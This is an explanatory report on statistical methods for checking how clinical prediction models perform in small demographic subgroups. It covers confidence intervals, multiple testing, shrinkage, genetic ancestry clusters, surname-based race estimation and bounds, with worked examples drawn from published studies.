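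The simple margin formula fails when there are very few cases. If a model flags 8 of 10 cases, the formula gives an interval of 55% to 105%. If it flags all ten, the interval has no width. Wilson's method, a standard alternative, gives 49% to 94% for 8 of 10 and 72% to 100% for all ten. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which measures how much similarly accurate models disagree about the same patients, used simulations to test simple intervals for that measure. They contained the true value 95.6% of the time in groups of 200, but only 91.4% in groups of 10.

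Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If a model flags 80% of cases overall and misses both cases in a group of two, this proves little, because it would happen by chance 4% of the time. With ten cases, the model would have to miss at least six before a two-sided test at the 5% level found a problem. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated similar limits for the share of people who receive a favourable decision. If 90% of the population gets an unfavourable decision, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if every member gets one.

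### Gaps that arise by chance

Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 80% in every group. The measured sensitivities will still differ, and the average gap between the best and worst groups grows with the number of groups.

| Number of groups | Average gap with 50 cases each | Average gap with 500 cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 12 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 6 points |
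| 26 | 22 points | 7 points |

A hospital that goes from 4 broad categories to 26 detailed groups should expect a larger gap between groups even if the model works equally well for everyone. If the true sensitivity were 80% in each of ten groups of 50 cases, the worst group's measured sensitivity would be about 71% on average. Retesting that group on new patients would probably give a result of around 80%, so a second test is a good check on an alarming result.

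Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways to summarize differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. All six overstated the true differences. The researchers proposed a correction for one of them, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average variance due to chance

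For example, suppose ten groups with 50 cases each have an average sensitivity of 80%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between groups. The observed variance is 8² = 64. Chance accounts for about 80 × 20 ÷ 50 = 32 of this, which leaves 32. The true standard deviation is therefore about 5.7 points rather than 8. Chance variation also made detailed groups look too different from each other in the Boston emergency department study.

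The corrected figure also needs an interval, but the usual method, the bootstrap, can give a misleading one. It repeatedly draws new samples from the original data, with some patients appearing more than once, and each new sample adds its own chance variation to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. The ordinary bootstrap interval excluded zero in all 1,000 repetitions. When they subtracted both sources of chance variation, the intervals contained the true variance at least 93% of the time in each of four scenarios.

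The correction can change a study's conclusion. Lum and colleagues tested a model that predicts income from US census data. With ordinary intervals, its sensitivity appeared to differ between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

### Testing many groups at once

If a hospital makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model works equally well for everyone. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so each p-value has to be at or below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less.

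However, the hospital then misses more real differences. With 290 cases in each group, the chance of detecting the gap between 80% and 70% falls from 80% to 41%. The hospital would need about 550 cases in each group to bring that chance back to 80%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075 and so on, then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and flags that group and every group before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. An uncorrected analysis would flag four groups, Benjamini–Hochberg three and Bonferroni one.

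Neither correction can show that the unflagged groups are safe. In an internal check, a false alarm may take up only a few hours of an analyst's time, while a missed failure can harm patients for years. A hospital could reasonably use uncorrected results to decide which groups to investigate, and correct only the results it publishes. It can also reduce the number of tests by choosing the groups and measures before seeing the results.

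Cherian and Candès (2023) used the bootstrap to calculate limits on a model's performance gaps that hold for many groups at once. Their method can flag groups for which a model performs poorly and certify groups for which it performs adequately. A group with few cases has wide limits, so the method often can't flag or certify it.

### Pooling hospitals and years

The most direct remedy is to find more cases. An analyst can pool cases from several hospitals or years and calculate the share the model flagged. Pooling 50 cases from each of four hospitals would give 200, which reduces the margin of error from 11 percentage points to 5.5.

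This assumes that the model is equally sensitive at all four hospitals. If true sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin for the average hospital is:

1.96 × √(5² ÷ 4 + 80 × 20 ÷ 200) ≈ 7.4 points

Collecting more cases at the same four hospitals shrinks only the second term, so adding hospitals is the only way to shrink the first. The average may also be wrong for any one of the four, so an analyst should check each hospital's result before combining the results.

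The hospitals also have to define the group the same way. One hospital's "Southeast Asian" group may include Filipino patients while another's does not. Pooling years can bring in older results that no longer apply if the hospital has since updated the model or changed how it treats patients.

Repeat visits can make a sample seem larger than it is. Suppose a group has 500 cases from 100 patients, with five visits each. If the correlation between the model's errors on visits by the same patient is 0.5, the effective number of cases is:

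500 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 167

One way to allow for this is to resample whole patients when calculating the intervals. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) did so for test data with 132,751 rows from 3,329 women, or about 40 rows per woman.

More data may also be needed to improve a model once a test has found a problem. In a 2022 study, Pfohl and colleagues tried training a separate model for each group, balancing the groups in the training data, and choosing the model that did best for its worst-served group. With few exceptions, these methods did no better than ordinary training on everyone's data.

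### Shrinking estimates toward the broad group

When no more cases are available, an analyst can combine a detailed group's result with that of its broad category. A multilevel model does this by assuming that the detailed groups' true sensitivities are scattered around the category's average. It then moves each group's result toward that average, and moves it further if the group has fewer cases:

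estimate = average + *w* × (group's result − average)

*w* = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance due to chance)

Suppose the category's average is 80% and the true variance between groups is 32, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the model flags 60% of cases in one detailed group. The table shows how the estimate for that group depends on its number of cases, *n*, using 80 × 20 ÷ *n* for the variance due to chance.

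| Cases | Flagged | Weight *w* | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.17 | 77% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 500 | 300 | 0.91 | 62% |

Shrinkage usually makes group estimates more accurate. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested several shrinkage methods on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Dividing a sample by race, age and sex gave 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. One sample had only six Hispanic women over 80. The shrunken estimates were much closer to the population's true values than estimates calculated separately for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer.

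Herlihy and colleagues' own method doesn't move every group toward the same average. It fits a regression in which each group's performance can depend on its race, age and sex, on clinical factors such as earlier hospital visits, and on a separate term for that group. It chooses the coefficients that minimize:

sum over groups of (estimate − result)² ÷ variance due to chance + *λ* × sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes

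Each group keeps its own result if *λ* is zero, and all groups get the same estimate if it is very large. The researchers chose a value in between by testing how well different values predicted data they had set aside. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then use results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. The resulting confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

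*Model-based metrics* (2021) instead uses the whole sample to model how predicted risks are distributed in each group, then calculates performance from that distribution. In Herlihy and colleagues' tests, the method's intervals were narrower still but missed the true value too often.

These comparisons measured average accuracy across groups, and a method can improve the average while making the estimate for an unusual group worse. Suppose the true sensitivity for the group with ten cases in the table is 60%. The shrunken estimate is 77%, with an interval of about 67% to 87%, so a hospital that investigates anything below 70% would not investigate this group. The unadjusted result has a wider interval, 31% to 83%, but it includes the true value.

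The multilevel model assumes that, before seeing the results, there is no reason to expect the clinical model to perform worse for one group than another. That would be wrong if, for example, the clinical model relies on written descriptions of symptoms and most patients in one small group speak little English. Adding language to the regression would help, because the group's estimate would then move toward those for groups with similar language needs. The method also needs enough groups to estimate how much they really differ. With only three or four, the observed variance between groups can easily be smaller than the variance expected from chance. The estimated true variance is then zero, and every group gets the category's average.

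A hospital should publish a small group's unadjusted result next to the shrunken one, which has been pulled toward the results of other groups. If the two differ greatly, the shrunken figure mostly reflects other groups' patients.

### Borrowing information from other patients

In *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) studied a model that a health system in the US Midwest used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. They used information from patients the model had never scored. The outcome was readmission or death within 30 days. Because a transfer might have prevented the outcome, they estimated how many patients would have been readmitted or died without a transfer.

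The records contained 48 different answers to the ethnicity question and eight to the race question. But the test data covered only 3,649 patients, so the researchers combined the answers into five groups: Hispanic, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Black and White. They put 14 Pacific Islanders in the Asian group and left out patients who had chosen "other" or several races.

The method has three steps. The first rewrites a group's false negative rate in terms of the overall rate:

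group's rate = overall rate × (group's share of missed cases ÷ group's share of all cases)

If the model misses 20% of all cases, and a group accounts for 10% of cases but 15% of missed ones, the group's false negative rate is 20% × 15/10 = 30%.

In the second step, the researchers estimate these shares with statistical models instead of counting the group's few cases. One model uses information such as illnesses, medicines and test results to estimate each patient's probability of having the outcome. A patient with a probability of 30% counts as 0.3 of a case. Another model estimates the probability that a patient with given characteristics belongs to the group.

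The third step brings in external data, in this case 8,449 patients from the same health system who had no matching positive test and risk score. Their records can still help to estimate who belongs to which group:

combined estimate = *α* × external estimate + (1 − *α*) × internal estimate

The method chooses the weight *α* that best predicts group membership in the test data, so it borrows little if the external patients are too different. In this study *α* was 0.004, so the external data contributed almost nothing and any improvement came from the first two steps.

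Those steps made the estimate for Black patients much more precise, although the model had missed only 11 cases among the Black patients available for the older method. They did not produce a usable estimate for the smallest group, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the test data, or about 55 people. The interval for that group's false negative rate ran from 0 to 1.

The second step assumes that a patient's group adds no information about risk beyond the patient's clinical details. Wastvedt and colleagues found in simulations that the method was robust to some violations of this assumption. But in the Boston emergency department, the same symptoms and illnesses were linked to risks that differed between detailed groups. If a group's risk is higher than its clinical details suggest, the method could miss the extra cases and make the model look better than it is.

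### An echocardiogram study with too few patients

*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* shows that a perfect score can mean little. It tested two models, SAMIL and PanEcho, that look for a narrowed aortic valve in ultrasound scans of the heart. It used 599 scans from Tufts Medical Center in Boston, which the researchers had divided into three overlapping arrangements of training and test data. The table gives 95% intervals for the AUROC and leaves out seven scans with no recorded race.

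| | Scans in the data | Scans in each test set | SAMIL | PanEcho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 100–106 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.71–0.98 |
| Asian | 43 | 6–7 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Black | 27 | 4–5 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.00–1.00 |
| Latino | 17 | 3–8 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.00–1.00 |

PanEcho ranked every Black patient's scan correctly in all three test sets, but the interval for its AUROC still ran from 0 to 1. SAMIL's AUROC for Black patients was 0.50 in two test sets and 1.00 in the third. With two diseased and two healthy patients, there are only four diseased-healthy pairs to compare, so reversing the order of one pair can change the AUROC by 0.25.

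The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence that either model worked for these groups. They did not conclude that the models were biased or fair. They suggested deliberately recruiting more patients from small groups, since a larger random sample would add few such patients. Better use of existing records helped a little. The "Other" group in an earlier description of the data turned out to be mostly Asian patients and people with no recorded race.

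### How audit tools treat small groups

Epic, a large maker of EHR software, released a free tool in 2024 that helps hospitals test AI models and includes analyses by demographic group, according to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models* (2024). Epic's documentation describes plots of sensitivity and other measures for each group, with the group's size in the legend. A sample configuration in Epic's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* sets "censor_min_count" to 10. The name suggests that the tool hides groups below that size. If the limit applies to patients rather than cases, the tool would still plot sensitivity for a group of 100 patients with only three cases.

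Other tools calculate the uncertainty directly. *Fairmetrics* (Smith and Gao, 2025) presents a package for the statistical language R that gives an interval with each fairness measure. Ferrara and colleagues use a standard test if each count in the comparison is at least 30. If any count is lower, they use a Bayesian test, which works better with small numbers.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, present a tool that flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. They also calculate the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect:

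minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ cases in the smallest group)

Among simulated patients with 16 diseases, error rates differed by up to 11 percentage points between age groups, but the differences were not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group had about 30 cases, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points, and the test could easily have missed a real difference. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest group had about three cases and the minimum detectable gap was 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap.

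The formula is a rough guide because it treats both groups being compared as if they were as small as the smallest group. For race, the minimum detectable gap was 60 points, yet a measured gap of 27 points was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. Still, printing the minimum detectable gap next to each result would stop readers from taking "not significant" to mean "equal".

*Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI* (Xu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the shortage of cases. Its tool, EquiLense, finds patients from different groups with similar clinical details and compares the risks that a model predicts for them. It can use every matched patient, whether or not they had the outcome, but a difference between two predictions doesn't show which one is wrong. Small groups also remain a problem. Only 166 of the study's 59,047 surgical patients were Native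 American, and the 20% of the data kept for testing would include about 33 of them.

### A rule for reporting

Researchers often leave small groups out of subgroup analyses. *MoMA* (2025), which introduces a system for clinical prediction, dropped its comparison of White and non-White patients for one task because there were too few non-White cases. Omitting the result avoids reporting a misleading number, but it also hides that nobody knows how well the model works for those patients.

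A better report gives the number of patients, the number of cases and a confidence interval for every group, unless privacy rules prohibit publishing very small counts. It also gives an interval for the gap between groups, because checking whether two groups' intervals overlap can mislead. With 200 cases in each group, sensitivities of 80% and 70% have overlapping intervals (74% to 86% and 64% to 76%), but the interval for the gap is about 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero.

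Before the analysis, the hospital should decide how large a gap would matter. In this invented example, the limit is 10 points. The last two columns compare each group with group A.

| | Patients | Cases | Flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Gap (95% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80% (78–82) | | |
| Group B | 10,000 | 500 | 395 | 79% (75–82) | 1 point lower (5 lower to 3 higher) | No important difference |
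| Group C | 8,000 | 400 | 256 | 64% (59–69) | 16 points lower (11 to 21 lower) | Model does worse |
| Group D | 400 | 20 | 15 | 75% (53–89) | 5 points lower (27 lower to 9 higher) | Not enough data |

Neither group B nor group D differs significantly from group A, so a report that gave only p-values would make them look the same. For group B, the whole interval is within the 10-point limit, so the hospital can rule out an important gap. For group D, the true gap could be zero, or it could be more than 20 points. The result for Hispanic patients was similarly inconclusive in the prognosis study that resampled whole patients. They had the lowest AUROC of any ethnic group, 0.82, but the interval was so wide that it included every other group's result, and the study drew no conclusion about a difference.

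The hospital would need about 165 cases in group D for a good chance of detecting a 10-point gap. At the current rate, that means 3,300 patients, eight times as many as it has. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which proposes a way to train fairer models, recommends treating such a group as unresolved and looking for other evidence. The hospital could check which inputs the model uses, whether they are reliable for group D, and how staff act on its predictions. Reviewing the records of the five missed patients might show that the model failed for the same reason each time, though it would not give a better estimate of sensitivity.

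## Which finer description should be used, and can it be inferred when it is missing?

The best way to divide patients depends on why a model might fail. Grouping them by ethnic group, country of birth, language, genetic ancestry or income can reveal errors that don't show up in the other groupings, so a hospital usually needs more than one. If a patient's race is missing, analysts can estimate a broad category such as "Asian" from the surname and address. This works well for large groups but badly for the smallest, and the usual method can't identify a detailed group such as Vietnamese.

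### What each description can reveal

| Description | An error it could expose | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described ethnic group | A heart risk equation overestimates risk much more for Chinese patients than for Filipino patients | A model works badly for patients on low incomes in every ethnic group |
| Country of birth | A model that relies on past diagnoses underestimates risk for recent immigrants, whose US records are short | A model fails for Kurdish patients, whom the data count with everyone else born in Iraq or Turkey |
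| Preferred language | A model that reads doctors' notes misses symptoms that patients described through an interpreter | A model underestimates risk for Samoan patients, many of whom prefer English |
| Genetic ancestry | A genetic risk score built mainly on Europeans works badly for other patients | A model works badly for patients who can't afford regular tests |
| Income or neighbourhood | A model that treats past care as a sign of need underestimates how ill poorer patients are | A heart risk equation is wrong for Chinese patients but not for their Filipino neighbours with the same income |

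The California studies of PREVENT found the heart risk error. *Diverse Genomes, Shared Health* (Haas, Margolis and colleagues, 2025) reported the genetic error after testing polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants. Among patients of European ancestry in Los Angeles, the 10% with the highest scores for type 1 diabetes included 41% of those who had the disease. The scores performed worse in other ancestry groups, though smaller samples explain part of the decline.

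The other errors are hypothetical, but treating past care as a sign of need has contributed to racial disparities in practice. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of a tool for allocating help with chronic diseases.

Neighbourhood can matter even within one racial group. Hudson and colleagues cite research on patients with diabetes, who should have their eyes examined every year. It found that White patients were less likely to have had the examination if they lived in areas with more Black residents. A model that relies on the examination results would therefore have less information about these White patients, and an analysis by race alone could easily overlook them.

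A description is most useful when it is close to the cause of the error. If a model fails for patients who need interpreters, the hospital can check how staff record what those patients say. If the hospital knows only that the model fails for Vietnamese patients, it still has to find out whether language, income, illness or something else is the cause.

### Groups found from DNA in Los Angeles

Caggiano, Boudaie and colleagues (2023), in *Disease risk and healthcare utilization among ancestrally diverse groups*, used DNA to find detailed groups among 35,968 UCLA Health patients, because the race field in their records was often empty or marked "other". The patients had joined UCLA Health's ATLAS biobank, which links DNA samples to health records.

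People with a common ancestor may have inherited identical stretches of DNA. The researchers measured how much of this DNA each pair of patients shared. A second program then sorted the patients into clusters whose members shared more of it with each other than with everyone else. It found 367 clusters, some with only two people. After the researchers merged clusters that barely differed genetically, 24 had at least 30 patients each, and these included 97.8% of the patients in the biobank.

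The researchers then named the clusters by comparing them with DNA samples from known populations or, where they had no such samples, by looking at the members' recorded race, language and religion. The names therefore depend partly on the records the method was meant to improve on, and patients might not choose them for themselves.

The study found 1,218 significant links between clusters and diagnoses, and the strength of some links differed greatly between clusters in the same broad category. Compared with everyone else in the biobank, patients in the Chinese cluster had 19 times the odds of a hepatitis B diagnosis (95% confidence interval 15 to 25), while those in the Japanese cluster had about the same odds (odds ratio 1.15, interval 0.5 to 2.8). Pulmonary fibrosis and lung transplants were more common in patients recorded as Latino, but this was mostly due to one Afro-Caribbean cluster.

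Use of care also varied. Patients in the Armenian cluster had 2.3 times the odds of visiting the emergency room, and those in the Iranian Jewish cluster had 1.8 times the odds. The 1997 federal categories count both groups as White, so a comparison of White patients with everyone else would not have shown these differences.

Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis with 93,937 patients and found 36 clusters of at least 30 people. Filipino patients had more high blood pressure and coronary artery disease than patients in the other Asian clusters, even after adjustment for body mass index. But Chinese and Korean patients had separate clusters in the first study and shared one in the second, so a hospital that relied on this method might not be able to compare its results from one year to the next.

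Neither study tested whether a model such as PREVENT works equally well in the detailed clusters. Both compared diagnoses, which also depend on who sees a doctor and what the doctor looks for. By 2020, a diagnosis of major depression was five times as common in the Ashkenazi Jewish cluster as in the Chinese one, but Caggiano and colleagues caution that this difference may not reflect the true rates of depression.

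### The case for ancestry and the case against

Genetic ancestry is most useful when the cause of an error is genetic. Caggiano and colleagues found that a variant that can cause familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, was present in 4.2% of gene copies in the Armenian cluster, 3.7% in the Lebanese Christian cluster and 2.9% in the Ashkenazi Jewish cluster, but about 0.1% in the rest of the biobank. A rule that used the race field to decide whom to test would treat most patients in these three clusters like any other White patient.

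DNA can also provide information about patients whose race field is empty, although it can't show what they would have answered. In the larger study, 46% of patients whose recorded race was "unknown" had DNA most similar to reference samples from Latin America, and 45% had DNA most similar to European samples. Some patients in either group might call themselves White, Hispanic or both.

Critics object that ancestry makes social differences look biological. People who share ancestors often share surroundings, as in the lead paint example, so a link between a cluster and a disease doesn't show that genes caused it. It is easier to mistake such a link for a genetic effect when the outcome is heart disease than when it is Armenian patients' visits to the emergency room. According to Medical Xpress' *Biobank study reveals disease risk, heath care use among LA's diverse population* (2023), the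 researchers traced some of the diagnoses they had linked to ancestry to a single medical centre. A hospital that added ancestry to its model might improve the predictions without noticing that one centre was diagnosing patients differently.

This objection is strong for most clinical models, though weak for genetic risk scores. Nothing suggests that DNA would explain why a model fails to predict unplanned returns to hospital, and asking patients about their ethnic group and language is much cheaper than sequencing them. The Los Angeles method also puts every patient in exactly one cluster, which is a poor fit for people with several ancestries.

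The 2023 National Academies report gave similar advice to geneticists. Clinical care was outside its remit, but much of its guidance applies to subgroup analyses too:

- Don't use race as a substitute for genetic variation.
- Measure environmental factors such as exposure to pollution directly where possible, instead of using a population label to represent them.
- Choose the description that suits the question, and consider using several for each person.
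- Apply the same kind of label to everyone, and explain how you assigned it.

The committee preferred "genetic similarity" to "genetic ancestry" in most studies, because researchers observe only the similarity and infer the ancestry from it. Under this approach, a researcher would say that someone's DNA resembles a sample of Yoruba people from Ibadan, rather than that the person has "African ancestry". By these standards, the Los Angeles study explained its labels well but applied them inconsistently. "Armenian" refers to an ethnic group or nationality, "Egyptian Christian" combines a nationality with a religion, and "Mexican and Central American" describes a region.

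The committee accepted race as a variable only in some studies of health disparities, because it may capture exposure to racism. Checking whether a model fails Black patients fits this exception. The National Academies went further in a later report, from 2025. According to The Pathologist's *Time to Rethink Race-based Research?*, they asked researchers to report how well technologies perform across racial and ethnic groups, and to include several economic and social measures where possible.

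Combining several descriptions can produce tiny groups. Ten ethnic groups, two language groups and three income bands give 60 combinations. An analyst can compare patients by one description at a time, or use a regression like the one Herlihy and colleagues designed for small groups.

### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Another approach starts from the model's behaviour instead of from names. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* tested this on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The researchers used a clustering program to sort 22,281 test images into 15 groups, based on the model's prediction for each image and a numerical summary of the image from CLIP, a general-purpose image model.

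| | Named groups, such as sex, race and type of image | Groups found by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
| AUROC | 0.82 to 0.88 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The researchers concluded that the algorithm exposes larger gaps than named groups do, but part of the difference in sensitivity comes from the method. The algorithm sorts images partly by the model's predictions, so it tends to group flagged images together. If it put every flagged image in one group and the rest in another, sensitivity would be 100% in the first and 0% in the second, regardless of who the patients were. The group with 98% sensitivity looks much like the first of these, because the model also flagged 98% of its healthy patients and the group's main feature was a high predicted risk.

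One of the more informative groups contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggested that the device was causing the model's errors. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of its sensitivity and its accuracy in healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 images labelled for pacemakers. The retraining did not use those labels, so the algorithm had found a real weakness without them.

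The method can't replace named groups. The researchers could describe a cluster only with recorded information. They knew that one cluster included many patients who needed interpreters, and another many Pacific Islanders, because the dataset had fields for both. For several clusters, they couldn't work out everything the patients had in common. Replacing CLIP with a model trained on biomedical images also produced different clusters.

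The algorithm may also miss a group that a hospital cares about. Suppose the heart model missed a larger share of Vietnamese patients than of others, but their X-rays and predicted risks looked like everyone else's. The algorithm would scatter these patients across all 15 clusters, and the problem would not show up in any of them. A hospital that has to check for discrimination by race or national origin therefore still needs those labels. The researchers recommend using the algorithm alongside traditional subgroup analysis, because it can suggest problems that nobody had thought to look for.

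### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When the race field is empty, US researchers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six groups: Hispanic, White, Black, Asian American or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial. The method starts with census figures on the race of people with the patient's surname, then adjusts them for the patient's neighbourhood using Bayes' rule:

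score for a group = group's share of people with the surname × (group's share of the neighbourhood ÷ group's share of the country)

Suppose Ms Lee's record doesn't give her race. The figures in this table are invented and, for simplicity, assume that everyone named Lee belongs to one of three groups. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the probabilities.

| | Share of people named Lee | Share of the country | Share of her neighbourhood | Score | Probability |
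|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 40% | 6% | 3% | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 22% |
| White | 40% | 60% | 15% | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 | 11% |
| Black | 20% | 12% | 36% | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 67% |

Judging by surname alone, Black is the least likely group for Ms Lee. But Black people are three times as common in her neighbourhood as in the country, which makes Black the most likely group once neighbourhood is included. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which isn't quite true, since Asian people named Pham and Patel tend to live in different places.

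If an analyst recorded every patient like Ms Lee as Black, a third of the labels would be wrong. It is better to keep the probabilities and count her as 0.67 of a Black patient, 0.22 of an Asian one and 0.11 of a White one.

In earlier research cited by Wastvedt and colleagues, BISG distinguished members of each of the four largest groups from everyone else with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.95. The AUROC was only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, the latter not far above chance. The method also has no category narrower than "Asian American or Pacific Islander". Lists of typical surnames can help identify more detailed groups, as in the Kaiser study by Gordon and colleagues, but they fail for names that several groups share.

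### Why estimated labels distort a gap

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 patients with a disease, and a model misses 20 of them in A and 40 in B. The true labels are missing. On average, the estimates give patients in B an 80% probability of belonging to B, and patients in A a 20% probability. The estimated false negative rate for B is then:

(40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.2) ÷ (100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2) = 36%

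The same calculation gives 24% for A, so a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 12 points. Wrong labels in the record shrink a gap in much the same way.

As with recorded labels, the gap can instead look too large if the label errors are related to the model's errors. Suppose that the patients in B whom the model misses mostly live in areas where nearly everyone belongs to B, and that these areas have few clinics. BISG would then assign the missed patients a higher probability of belonging to B (95% on average) than the patients in B whom the model caught (70%).

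| | True rate | Label errors unrelated to the model's errors | Label errors related to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Group B | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 20 | 12 | 24 |

Wastvedt and colleagues worked out the size of this bias. For the false negative rate, it is:

bias = [(1 − *w*) × *m* × *e*₁ − *w* × (1 − *m*) × *e*₂] ÷ *s*

Here *w* is the group's estimated rate, *m* is the rate for all patients and *s* is the group's true share of cases. The terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors in the group's estimated shares of missed cases and caught cases, respectively.

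In the first example, group B accounts for 40 of the 60 missed cases (66.7%), but its estimated share is 60%, so *e*₁ is −0.067. It accounts for 60 of the 140 caught cases (42.9%), but its estimated share is 45.7%, so *e*₂ is 0.029. With *w* = 0.36, *m* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, the bias is −0.04. Subtracting this from the estimated rate of 36% gives the true rate of 40%.

An analyst without the true labels doesn't know *e*₁ or *e*₂, so Wastvedt and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the lowest and highest results. If both errors could be anywhere from −0.07 to 0.07, group B's rate would be between 30% and 42%, before allowing for chance.

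They also offer a simpler limit on the bias, which needs only the group's estimated rate and its estimated and true shares of all cases. This limit can fail if the errors among missed and caught cases go in opposite directions, as they do here. The estimates correctly assign B half of all cases, so the formula gives a maximum bias of zero, even though the estimated rate is 4 points too low.

The researchers used data on 100,000 Medicare patients to test the method on a model that selects older women for further osteoporosis tests. If label errors were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in false positive rates between racial groups remained, even when the researchers assumed large label errors. If they were closely related and the estimated group sizes were off by 20%, the ranges for all the groups overlapped. The correction depends on accurate osteoporosis rates for each group,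 so it is hardest to use for the groups with the poorest data. The researchers had to leave out Asian, Pacific Islander and multiracial women because they couldn't find accurate rates for them.

### Giving bounds instead of a guess

Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, asked what an analyst can conclude about a detailed group without guessing anyone's label. Suppose the analyst knows only the rate *r* of a disease in a broad category and the share *s* of the category's members who belong to the detailed group. The group's own rate must then lie between:

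lowest = (*r* − (1 − *s*)) ÷ *s*, or 0 if that is negative

highest = *r* ÷ *s*, or 100% if that is larger

The value is highest if everyone with the disease belongs to the detailed group, and lowest if as many of them as possible belong to other groups.

They tried this on 25,500 Asian adults in a national US health survey, 9.0% of whom had diabetes. The survey had recorded detailed groups, so they could compare the bounds with the actual rates.

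| | Share of Asian adults | Bounds on diabetes rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22.8% | 0% to 39.3% | 6.4% |
| Filipino | 19.8% | 0% to 45.5% | 10.0% |
| Asian Indian | 22.1% | 0% to 40.7% | 11.2% |
| Other Asian | 36.0% | 0% to 24.9% | 8.4% |

The bounds are correct but too wide to help a doctor decide whom to test. An analyst can narrow them by making extra assumptions, for example that each group's rate lies within the range that studies have found in other racial and ethnic groups. Venkataramani and colleagues point out that even then, the analyst might be unable to tell whether diabetes is twice as common in Asian Indian adults as in Chinese adults, or half as common.

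The same formula applies to a model's errors. In an earlier example, a model missed 23% of cases in a broad category, where one detailed group accounted for 90% of the cases and another for 10%. The bounds on the false negative rate are 14% to 26% for the large group and 0% to 100% for the small one. The result for the whole category therefore does not narrow the range for the small group, and no statistical method can narrow it without more data or an assumption.

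Bounds are also useful when a form changes. In October 2025, Venkataramani and colleagues put the new combined federal question on race and ethnicity to 955 people who had earlier answered the old pair of questions. About 12% answered differently, and the number counted as Hispanic rose from 112 to 154. From the diabetes rate among the 112 and the overlap between the two sets of answers, the researchers could tell only that the rate among the 154 was between 9% and 39%. The actual rate was 13.6%. An organisation that asks both versions for a while can measure such rates directly.

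### When to infer and when to ask

Inferring race is defensible when a hospital wants to check a model's performance in large, broad groups and many patients have no recorded race. The hospital should use probabilities, report a range that allows for label errors, and keep the estimates out of patients' records, where a doctor could mistake them for the patients' own answers. An estimated performance gap can then justify collecting better data, even if it isn't accurate enough to publish.

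Estimates are not good enough for decisions about one person. The 2026 cholesterol guideline lists Filipino ancestry as a reason to consider treatment sooner, but a patient named Santos could be Filipino, Mexican or Portuguese. A surname also can't show whether someone needs an interpreter, how they describe their gender, or whether they consider themselves multiracial. Estimating the race of a patient who has declined to state it is hard to reconcile with that refusal, even for research.

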